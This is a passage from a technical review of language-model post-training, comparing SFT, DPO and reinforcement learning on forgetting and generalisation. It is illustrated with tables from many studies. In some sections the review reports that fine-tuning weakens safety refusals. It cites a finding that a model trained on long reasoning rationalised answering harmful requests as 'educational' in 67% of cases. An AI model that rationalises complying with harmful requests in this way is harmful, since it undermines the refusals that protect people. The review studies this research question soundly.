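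EuroLLM's own answers were also offline data, because the starting model generated them all before training began. On the Danish tests, Zhang and colleagues compared this with online DPO, which sampled new answers as the model changed. The offline version gained about 0.6 points, while the online version stayed within 0.2 points of where it started. The researchers suspect that repeatedly scoring the model's latest answers amplified the reward model's biases. The online version also had only 16 answers per prompt to choose from, and they call the result suggestive.

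### How fresh the samples need to be

Several of the successful online methods also reused samples. In Tajwar and colleagues' test with short answers, PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one, probably because it ignores samples that have become too unlike the current policy. Supervised training on the model's best samples, which has no such safeguard, improved with two updates per sample but got worse with too many.

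For their online runs, Swamy and colleagues sampled from the SFT or DPO model before a round of training, then trained on those samples. A single set of fresh samples was therefore enough to beat offline DPO.

Old samples can even be better than new ones. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that chooses among $K$ options with known average rewards and draws new samples only once every $S$ steps. The paper proves that the learner eventually finds the best option for any fixed $S$, and that $S$ affects only how long the early phase lasts.

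Constantly refreshing the samples can be a disadvantage if the best option starts out rare. A common, fairly good option gains probability first, which makes the best one rarer. The pull towards the best option is proportional to its current probability, so it weakens too. With old samples, the best option keeps appearing at its original rate, so the pull doesn't weaken.

Each stage between refreshes minimises the forward KL to a reward-weighted copy of the old policy, which keeps some probability on good options that the policy rarely picks. With three options, the best of which starts at 1%, a policy trained with continual refreshing takes on the order of 10,000 steps to move away from the poorer options. Refreshing about every hundred steps reduces this to about 460 steps. Both figures leave out constant factors.

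Wang and colleagues assume known, positive rewards and unlimited samples, so their result doesn't account for errors in a learned reward model. It also doesn't support training indefinitely on a fixed dataset, because the learner must keep drawing fresh samples, however rarely, to be sure of reaching the best option.

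## Does on-policy training preserve earlier abilities?

Training a model for one task can damage its performance on others. A model that learns chemistry but stops refusing dangerous requests is fragile, even if it handles unfamiliar chemistry questions well. Since 2025, several groups have compared how much SFT and reinforcement learning make a model forget, and reinforcement learning has usually done less damage. The groups disagree about why. Most rewarded correct answers rather than answers that people prefer.

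### Similar gains, smaller losses

A model can forget less because it learned less, so a fair comparison has to account for how much each model learned. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They tried many hyperparameter settings for each training method, then compared how well the best models kept their old abilities at each level of success on the new task. The reward depended only on success, with no KL penalty.

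Scores on unrelated benchmarks stayed almost level as the model improved at the new task with reinforcement learning, but fell with SFT. The fall was sharpest when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large drop in the other scores. Increasing model size did not prevent this, since SFT on the chemistry questions produced the same trade-off at 7 and 14 billion parameters.

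Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar difference in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model to follow precise instructions, answer general knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles. The answers used for SFT came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the reinforcement learning method was GRPO. The table gives the results for the two larger models in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

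| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

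The loss is an average over the other tasks, which include two safety benchmarks, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. Chen and colleagues added these because fine-tuning often weakens refusals. GRPO's small losses suggest that most refusals survived, but a small average loss can include a large loss on one task. For example, Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, reports that a model trained using DPO with an added SFT term lost 0.6 points at extracting details from financial filings, 3.5 at writing commands for software tools and 30 at sorting queries into categories.

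Some of the forgetting may be more a change in how the model responds than a loss of ability. After SFT on arithmetic puzzles, the Llama 8B model's win rate in a chat test fell from 41.6% to zero, while after GRPO it was 42.0%. The zero suggests that the SFT model had started to treat every request as a puzzle. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little retraining or a well-chosen prompt recovered abilities that seemed lost. But SFT also changes the model internally. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a measure close to 1 for unchanged models, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the SFT model scored 0.56.

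### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best was the forward KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$ to the trained model $\pi$, averaged over prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

To test whether KL divergence predicts forgetting, the researchers ran hundreds of experiments on a small network that had learned to recognise clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much worse it got at recognising clothing. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$),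 and the same curve fitted both SFT and reinforcement learning. Measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained only 34–58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

If distance is what matters, SFT should do as well as reinforcement learning when its examples stay close to the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by calculating, for each image, the distribution over correct labels that was closest to the starting network's. SFT on labels drawn from this ideal distribution forgot less than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a reinforcement-learned network also matched that network's balance of learning and forgetting. In this setting, then, reinforcement learning's advantage came from the answers it led the network to learn, and SFT could learn the same answers if someone supplied them. Calculating the ideal distribution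 is easy with ten possible labels, but nobody can do it for all good essays.

### Why a reward for success favours nearby answers

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer half the time, right answer A 40% of the time and right answer B 10% of the time. There are many ways to become always right, and some involve much larger changes than others:

| Policy | Wrong | A | B | KL divergence from the start |
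|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0 |
| Right answers in their old proportions | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0.69 |
| Always A | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Always B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.30 |

The second row is the starting model conditioned on being right. Its divergence from the starting model is $0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.4} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.1} = \log 2$, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which is the smallest possible for a policy that is always right. A reward for correctness gives A and B the same score, so it does not favour B. SFT on answers from a teacher who always writes B moves the model more than three times as far.

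Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this for policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO. Among the policies $\Pi$ that the model can represent and the policies $P^*$ that are always right, training converges to

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \,\in\, P^* \cap\, \Pi} \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Their proof treats training as repeated rounds of sampling answers, keeping the right ones and fitting the policy to those. It assumes that:

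- there are finitely many answers, each simply right or wrong;
- the policies in $\Pi$ form an exponential family (a mathematically convenient set of distributions) and give every answer some probability;
- $\Pi$ contains, at least as a limit, a policy that is always right;
- each round fits the kept answers exactly, or with errors that add up to a finite total.

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form such a family. The last condition is also hard to meet, because GRPO usually takes only one or two steps on each batch. If the model had a separate adjustable score for each answer, the first step would raise A's score four times as much as B's, because A appears four times as often. The policy would then drift towards always giving A, which would put it between 0.69 and 0.92 nats from the original model. That is still much closer than if it always gave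 B, but its right answers would become less varied.

The theorem uses the reverse KL divergence, while the best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL divergence. In this example, both are smaller for the policy that keeps the old proportions than for the one that nearly always gives B. If training leaves each suppressed answer with a 1% probability, the forward divergence is about 1.6 nats for the first policy and 3.2 for the second.

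### Own samples or negative examples

SFT has neither fresh samples nor a negative gradient from bad answers, and the absence of either could explain why it forgets more. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these with four training methods on the chemistry questions:

| | Current model's own answers | Fixed answers from other models |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers | GRPO | SimPO |
| Right answers only | 1–0 REINFORCE | SFT |

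SimPO (simple preference optimisation) is a relative of DPO, used here to contrast right answers with wrong ones. 1–0 REINFORCE samples answers from the current model and trains only on the right ones. 1–0 REINFORCE preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The source of the answers mattered much more than whether wrong answers were included, so training on the model's own samples appears to be what preserves its abilities. However, SimPO and GRPO also use different losses, and the experiment covered only one task.

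In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. By the end, its accuracy on each task had fallen from its best level by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO. On MMMU, a general test of questions about images, SFT reduced the score from 52.1% to 40.1%, while GRPO raised it to 54.2%.

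Lai and colleagues attribute this to selective updates. If GRPO's sampled answers to a question are all right or all wrong, they all score the same as the group's average, so the reward produces no update. SFT keeps pushing the model towards the given answer even when the model has mastered the question or has no chance of solving it. They say their evidence for this explanation is empirical and that they have not proved it.

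Chen and colleagues argue against this explanation because plain REINFORCE, which doesn't compare answers with a group average, forgot almost as little as GRPO in most of their tests. That result doesn't rule the explanation out, since REINFORCE also makes no update when every answer scores zero. Their self-SFT experiment is stronger evidence against it, because it trained models only on correct answers that the starting model had written, which excluded every question the model could not solve. A small Llama model trained this way on general knowledge still lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 after GRPO. Lai and colleagues also tried removing questions that the model had failed in every trial attempt. By their account, this should have made little difference, but average forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points.

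Part of the difference in Lai and colleagues' main experiment may come from how much the models changed overall. SFT used a learning rate ten times that of GRPO and learned some tasks much better, scoring 62% on questions about medical images compared with GRPO's 41%. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the methods at equal success on the new task, which gives better evidence that reinforcement learning itself helps.

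Chen and colleagues and Lai and colleagues both found that the KL penalty contributed little to preserving earlier abilities. Without it, Lai and colleagues' GRPO model averaged 59.5% on the seven tasks instead of 60.0%, though training became unstable. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the penalty made a clear difference only for Llama models trained to follow instructions.

### An old peak and a new one

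These results seem to conflict with the usual description of SFT as mode-covering, which suggests it should keep old behaviour better. Chen and colleagues used a simulation with bell curves to explain why it may not. The target had a large peak for existing knowledge and a smaller one for the new task. They measured how much of each peak the policy covered, and stopped the simulation when coverage of the new-task peak had risen by 0.9.

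When the policy had one peak, that peak had to move away from the old task to reach the new one. Coverage of the old task fell by 0.64 with the forward KL (SFT) and 0.70 with the reverse KL (reinforcement learning), so SFT preserved slightly more. When the policy already had two peaks, the forward KL reduced coverage of the old task by 0.12, while the reverse KL moved the second peak to the new task and barely changed the first. Chen and colleagues think the two-peak case is closer to a language model, which can already behave in many ways.

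The SFT examples in this simulation came only from the new task, so they contained no evidence that the old peak should stay. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves for a similar model that the best fit to such data puts no weight on the old peak. If a fraction of the data comes from the old task, the best fit gives the old peak exactly that fraction of the weight. The reverse-KL target in that proof includes the old peak from the start, so the two methods differ in their targets as well as in the direction of the KL divergence.

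SFT may cause forgetting partly through individual tokens that contradict a confident prediction by the model. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that such tokens are common in SFT data but rare in text the model writes itself. The SFT loss is especially large for these tokens, and leaving them out of it almost eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues' simulation also suggests a limit to how well reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities. When they placed the new task further from the policy's second peak, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting too.

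### How often the samples need refreshing

Self-SFT causes forgetting, which is puzzling given Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem. Right answers sampled from the starting model follow the distribution closest to that model among those that are always right (the 80–20 split in the earlier example), so training on them should do little harm.

A likely explanation is that a few samples represent that distribution badly. Chen and colleagues drew five answers to each prompt, kept the right ones and trained on them twice. A model can learn those particular wordings instead of the wide range of answers they came from. The measured KL divergences fit this explanation. After training on instructions, the small Llama model's divergence from its starting point was 52 with self-SFT and 2.6 with GRPO. A distribution over ten digit labels is much easier to represent with samples.

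Refreshing the training data occasionally was enough to prevent most of the forgetting. Chen and colleagues had two Qwen models write new answers at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training prompts) and trained them on the correct ones with the ordinary SFT loss. The models matched or beat standard SFT on instructions and knowledge, with little or no forgetting. Models trained with SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run also forgot only slightly more than models trained with GRPO. To preserve earlier abilities, then, the samples need to be updated as the model changes, but not at every step.

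### Equal distance, unequal forgetting

KL divergence predicted forgetting less well outside Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, so it accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. When they trained a small Qwen model on general knowledge, self-SFT produced a third as much KL divergence as SFT but a slightly larger loss on other tasks (14.0 points compared with 11.9).

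*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared SFT with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model corrects text the model writes itself. Both methods moved the model almost equally far by another measure of distance, but it kept 83% of its earlier performance after SFT and 95% after distillation. This supports the view that training on the model's own samples matters, and casts doubt on distance as the full explanation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) likewise reports that KL divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting. In its tests on science questions, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits than SFT, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

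One weakness of the measure is that it uses prompts from the new task, although the damage appears on old ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a limit on forgetting that uses old prompts instead:

$$\text{change in old-task reward} \;\le\; B\sqrt{\frac{H\,D}{2}}$$

Here $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and $D$ is the average KL divergence per token between the old and new policies, measured on the old policy's answers to old prompts. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of 200 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 per token guarantees a loss of at most 0.1. A small divergence on new prompts gives no such guarantee unless the new prompts resemble the old ones.

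### When reinforcement learning forgets too

Luo and colleagues suspected that earlier tests had understated forgetting. Lai and colleagues' datasets were two to seven years older than the model they trained, which may have been pretrained on similar material. Luo and colleagues chose five tasks released in 2025, including navigation and financial charts, that their models initially scored low on or were less familiar with. The table shows a 4-billion-parameter model's results after training on the five tasks in sequence. GSPO is a variant of GRPO, and continual policy optimisation (CPO) is Luo and colleagues' own method.

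| Method | Accuracy just after learning each task | Accuracy on those tasks at the end | General benchmarks at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 64.3% |

The model averaged 59.5% on the general benchmarks before training. GRPO and GSPO caused less forgetting than SFT, but the models trained with them still lost 11 and 14 points on the new tasks. After GRPO, the model scored 15% on navigation, down from 21% before training. A KL penalty measured on the current task made the models learn less and did not consistently reduce forgetting.

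CPO records which weights changed most during each task and penalises further changes to them. Penalising changes to the same number of randomly chosen weights gave almost no improvement over GSPO. Training on the model's own samples therefore prevented some forgetting, but much of it had to be prevented by a separate method.

Tests with robots suggest a similar conclusion. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that models trained on a sequence of tasks forgot little with reinforcement learning but a lot when SFT replaced it. But reinforcement learning was only one of several components that prevented forgetting, and removing any of them brought the forgetting back.

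SFT can also do well in larger models when the examples suit them. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used SFT to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on answers from a larger Qwen model. The smaller Qwen model beat the models trained with reinforcement learning on a test of advanced science questions outside the training data. Gemma forgot much more widely than Qwen, probably because its own answers were less like the larger model's.

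### What changes with preference rewards

Like these methods, RLHF trains on the model's own answers, which helps preserve earlier abilities. But the argument that reinforcement learning favours the solution closest to the original model depends on all correct answers earning the same reward, and a reward model nearly always scores one good answer higher than another.

Suppose the reward model scores the wrong answer in the earlier example 0, A 1 and B 1.1. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives B and is 2.30 nats from the starting model, as far as the unhelpful SFT teacher would move it. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy gives B 65% of the time and is 1.17 nats away. The penalty could therefore matter more in RLHF than it did in Chen's and Lai's experiments. But it doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its earlier abilities, since InstructGPT was trained with a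 KL penalty and still lost some.

Behaviour taught by RLHF must also survive later training. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained models with GRPO, using a safety score for harmful requests and a helpfulness score for harmless ones. Later SFT on school mathematics lowered the safety score, and the drop was larger when the model's KL divergence from the safety-trained model was higher. Among models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, larger ones kept more of their safety training.

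Safety also declined when the later stage was reinforcement learning for helpfulness, so training on the model's own answers does not guarantee that refusals survive. A conflict between rewards may explain why Chen and colleagues found only small losses in comparison. Refusals do not affect a reward for arithmetic, but a reward for helpfulness can be higher when the model answers a request it should refuse.

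Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, found that forgetting in preference training also depends on the relationship between objectives. They used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one set of preferences and then another. Their score is the share of answer pairs on which the model favours the preferred answer more strongly than it did originally, so 50% means no overall change. On one dataset, the helpfulness score fell from 66.1% to 55.4% after training for harmlessness. On another, with a much stronger safety signal, the harmlessness score stayed at about 96% after training for helpfulness. All training was offline, so the study can't show whether fresh samples would have reduced the loss of helpfulness.

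Sabbaghi and colleagues propose making RLHF itself more resistant to later training. Their method looks for a policy whose reward would stay high even if fine-tuning moved it a limited KL distance in the worst direction. In practice, this replaces the average reward with

$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

which gives extra weight to low-scoring answers. Suppose one policy scores 1 on 95% of its answers and 0 on the rest, while another always scores 0.9. Ordinary RLHF prefers the first, because its average is 0.95. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the value they used for safety, the new objective gives the first policy only 0.58 and the second 0.9. Later fine-tuning could easily make the first policy's rare failures common.

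Models trained this way kept more of their refusals than those trained with ordinary GRPO, while learning the later task about equally well. The approach also helped when models were rewarded for correctness. Two models scored 73% on a mathematics test before SFT on programming. Afterwards, the one trained with ordinary GRPO scored 42% and the one trained with the new objective scored 65%.

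## Can supervised training catch up with better data?

"SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" is the title of a 2025 paper, and later researchers have tried to confirm, explain or refute it. The slogan combines three claims. The first is that RL has a better objective and would learn more than SFT from the same answers. The second is that RL's data match the model better because the model writes them. The third is that RL has more data because it samples many answers to each question, while an SFT set often has one. SFT could catch up with better data if RL's advantage comes from its data, but not if it comes from the objective.

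### New rules for two games

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and tested it under changed rules. In a card game, the model had to make 24 using each of four cards once. During training, jacks, queens and kings counted as 10, so a king, 2, 3 and 4 could give 10 × 3 − 2 − 4. At test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, so the same hand needed a different solution, such as 13 + 3 + 2 × 4. The prompt stated the card values. In a navigation task, the model followed directions through city streets. It chose compass directions in training and turns such as "slightly left" at test.

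Both tasks had a text version and an image version. Separate tests kept the rules the same and changed only the images. Every model started from the same SFT checkpoint and then received either PPO or more SFT, with the same amount of compute.

| Change at test | Starting model | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| New card values, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
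| Turns instead of compass directions, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Turns instead of compass directions, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Other cities instead of New York | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

Reinforcement learning (RL) raised every score, and further SFT lowered them all. With new card values, though, the gains from RL were small and depended on letting the model revise its answer after a program checked it. RL raised the score by 6.0 points with up to ten checks, but by only 0.5 with a single check. Ordinary RLHF is closer to the single check because it scores one answer.

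RL also needed SFT first. Without it, every run on the card game failed because the pretrained model wrote long, rambling replies that the program could not score. But when RL started from an over-trained SFT checkpoint, it could not restore performance under the new rules.

### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the same contrast in ordinary benchmarks. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on maths problems. They trained one copy with SFT on correct solutions, including the reasoning, from the larger Qwen3-32B. They trained another with reinforcement learning, using GRPO and rewarding correct final answers. Each figure below is the average of four tests.

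| | Before training | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks with little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

SFT did transfer to other kinds of reasoning, though less than RL did. The large difference is in the last row, where much of SFT's decline comes from forgetting earlier abilities. For example, the SFT model's score for following precise instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3, while the RL model scored 70.0.

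Huan and colleagues also surveyed more than 20 public models and found better transfer in those trained with RL. They measured transfer with an index that divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in maths. This index can mislead when the gain in maths is small. A second SFT model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, scored 742 for other reasoning, compared with 80 for the RL model, because it had hardly improved in maths and its score on one planning test had jumped from 10.7 to 69.3.

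In robotics, RL still outperformed a stronger SFT baseline. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier study in which robot policies succeeded in about 75% of unfamiliar scenes after RL and 55% after SFT. When the 2026 paper repeated the training, its SFT policy did better than the published one but clearly worse than RL.

None of these comparisons can separate the three claims, because each changed both the objective and the source of the answers. Huan and colleagues used the same questions for both methods, but GRPO trained the model on several of its own attempts at each question, including wrong ones.

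### Varied instructions and written-out reasoning

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) suspected that SFT models failed under new rules because they had learned to ignore the rules in the prompt. If every training prompt says that a king counts as 10, a model can fit the training data without using that sentence.

Lin and colleagues tested this with the card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After training with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", the models had to use numbers or other symbols, and their success rate was zero. In another test, the prompt asked for numbers but the program accepted only the old words. The two SFT models, based on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, succeeded 93% and 90% of the time, which shows that they could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the instructions.

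The remedy was to change the instructions from one training example to the next, for instance by naming the four moves with random words. Lin and colleagues also added written reasoning to the examples, separately and in combination with the varied prompts. The results for Qwen were:

| Training | Sokoban, familiar | Sokoban, moves renamed with random symbols | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, new values | Cards, five instead of four |
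|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 84% | 9% | 7% | 1% |
| SFT, reasoning | 100% | 22% | 28% | 86% | 26% |
| SFT, both | 100% | 100% | 40% | 89% | 29% |
| RL | 90% | 55% | 10% | 80% | 22% |

Varied prompts fixed the failure on renamed moves, and reasoning helped with harder puzzles. The same SFT objective worked with better examples, so it did not cause the collapse that Chu and colleagues had seen.

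The comparison with RL is less even, partly because RL did not get the varied prompts. Llama trained with RL solved only 43% of the familiar Sokoban puzzles, so its poor results on the unfamiliar ones are weak evidence about transfer. It still beat the best SFT model at five-card hands, 37% to 23%. The best SFT models also learned indirectly from RL, because their training data included written reasoning from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task with RL.

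*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the gap to the training data. It studies models that handle images and text, and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap.

### Longer training and better examples

Huan and colleagues may also have got their result because they stopped training too early. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same base model and teacher, with about 20,000 maths problems. After one pass through the data, the pattern was much the same, with large gains in maths and small gains or losses elsewhere. But when training continued for eight passes, scores on several unrelated tests fell and then rose above their starting level. Early in training, the model wrote very long answers and pursued unproductive approaches. Later, its answers became shorter and more accurate.

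Training repeatedly on a small set of examples worked better than training once on a larger set. With the same 640 training steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000 examples. Overfitting became severe only with both 16 passes and a high learning rate that never decreased.

The type of example mattered too. These are the scores of Qwen3-14B-Base after eight passes through sets of equal size:

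| Training examples | Competition maths | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Maths, with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same, with only the final write-up | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| The same problems, with short human solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| An arithmetic game, with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

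The game, called Countdown, resembles Chu and colleagues' card game. It teaches almost no mathematics, yet its examples improved the model's competition maths far more than the write-ups of real maths problems did. The model seems to have learned to try a step, check it and go back if it fails, which is useful in many subjects. Someone who tested SFT using only the short human solutions, which often skip steps, would have concluded that SFT does not generalise.

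This worked only in capable models. A version with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse on every test. The training also weakened refusals. After training on long reasoning, the 14-billion-parameter model produced excuses for answering harmful requests, such as calling them educational. Ren and colleagues found such excuses in 67% of its responses to harmful requests, compared with 31% after training on the write-ups and 6% before training.

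Ren and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO using the same questions and number of updates. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests, while results on general abilities were mixed. They do not claim that SFT is better in general, since total computation differed and GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward. The SFT model was also trained on a stronger model's full solutions, while the GRPO model received feedback only on whether its own answers were right. The experiment shows that SFT can do well with good demonstrations, but not how the two objectives would compare on the same data.

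### As many answers as reinforcement learning used

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the source and amount of SFT data separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on twelve sets of general reasoning tasks. GRPO, with eight attempts at each problem, raised the model's maths average from 42.7 to 50.9 and its general reasoning average from 33.8 to 43.8.

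The first SFT datasets had one correct answer per problem. Some used answers from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and others used answers from the GRPO-trained model. Training on either source gave about the same maths score as RL but a lower score on general reasoning. The GRPO-trained model's answers worked better than Qwen3-14B's, and a mixture of 70% from the GRPO-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B worked best. Both similarity to what the learner would write and a little variety therefore helped.

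Some of the gap may have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the model scored 9.2% before training, 45.7% after RL and 1.1% after SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers. Questions usually have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. A score of 1.1% suggests the model often failed to give its answer in the expected format. MMLU-Pro and two other tests account for about four-fifths of RL's ten-point gain in average score.

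Hou and colleagues then increased the amount of data. RL had used about 138,000 answers, and they matched SFT to it in several ways:

| What the SFT set matched | Number of answers | General reasoning compared with RL |
|---|---|---|
| Problems, one correct answer each | About 15,000 | Clearly lower |
| Problems that RL had solved at least once | About 10,000 | Lower, but better than the first set |
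| RL's correct answers | About 39,000 | Slightly lower |
| All of RL's answers, right and wrong | About 138,000 | About equal |
| The same, 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B | About 138,000 | Higher |

A further experiment suggested that the extra data, not just the extra computation, caused the improvement. Adding about 98,000 answers with wrong conclusions helped, even though the SFT loss treats every example as correct. Hou and colleagues suggest that many of these answers contain good intermediate steps.

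This is the best evidence that the amount of data explains much of RL's reported advantage. Ordinary SFT reached the same level of transfer, so RL's objective was not necessary for that transfer. But 90% of the best mixture came from a model that had already been trained with RL. The researchers also used the record of the RL run to decide which problems to include and how many right and wrong answers to collect for each. A developer therefore could not use this recipe to avoid reinforcement learning.

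Hou and colleagues attribute the effect of scale to rare solution methods. They had another model label the methods in each answer and found 138, many of them uncommon. Larger data sets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on those sets used rare methods more often and more successfully on general tests. This fits their explanation but does not prove it. They counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times, so a set eight times as large would cover more methods even with the same mix of methods.

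They also prove a result for a very small network. Each question has $K$ correct answers, each linked to its own clue, and each test prompt contains only one clue. The SFT data mostly show one of the answers to each question. RL learns all $K$ answers equally well because each earns the same reward. SFT also does well on answers that make up at least $1/\log K$ of its examples for a question, but it is right at most half the time on those that make up at most $1/K$.

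With $K = 1{,}000$, those shares are about 14% and 0.1%. At most six answers to a question can each have a 14% share, so the theorem does not show that SFT can master a long list of rare methods. The theorem also makes RL's task easier than it is in practice, because the RL learner in the proof follows the exact average reward and never has to find a rare answer by sampling. In Qu's experiments with combined operations, two models failed because they did have to find rare answers that way.

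### Copying the record of a reinforcement learning run

Testing the effect of the objective alone requires training both methods on the same answers. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*. They saved every answer that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote during 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths. They then trained the original model on those answers with the SFT loss, in the original order and with one update per batch. In this second run, they kept the wrong answers and did not use the rewards.

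The copy followed the RL model's progress almost exactly. In a separate run, the two models' scores on tests of mathematics, science and logic puzzles differed by an average of between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points. The science questions were outside the training subject, so the copy had picked up the RL model's ability to transfer to science as well as its skill in maths.

Repeating the RL updates on the saved answers failed. With a right-or-wrong reward, those updates push a new model $\hat\pi$ to increase

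$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+\,\|\,\hat\pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the model that wrote the batch and $\pi^+$ is the same model restricted to its correct answers. The first term pulls the new model towards the correct answers. The second pushes it away from the model that wrote them. That push is zero while the two models are identical, but any small difference makes it grow, and in the simplest version accuracy on a maths test fell almost to zero within 100 steps. SFT reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$, so it corrects small differences instead of enlarging them.

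The order of the batches mattered. When Sheng and colleagues trained the copy on them in reverse order, its accuracy on the maths test rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, while it was learning from the RL model's latest answers. Its accuracy then fell back to 57% as the answers came from earlier in the RL model's training. Copying a model's answers helps if that model is better than the copy, even when some of the answers are wrong, and does harm if it is worse.

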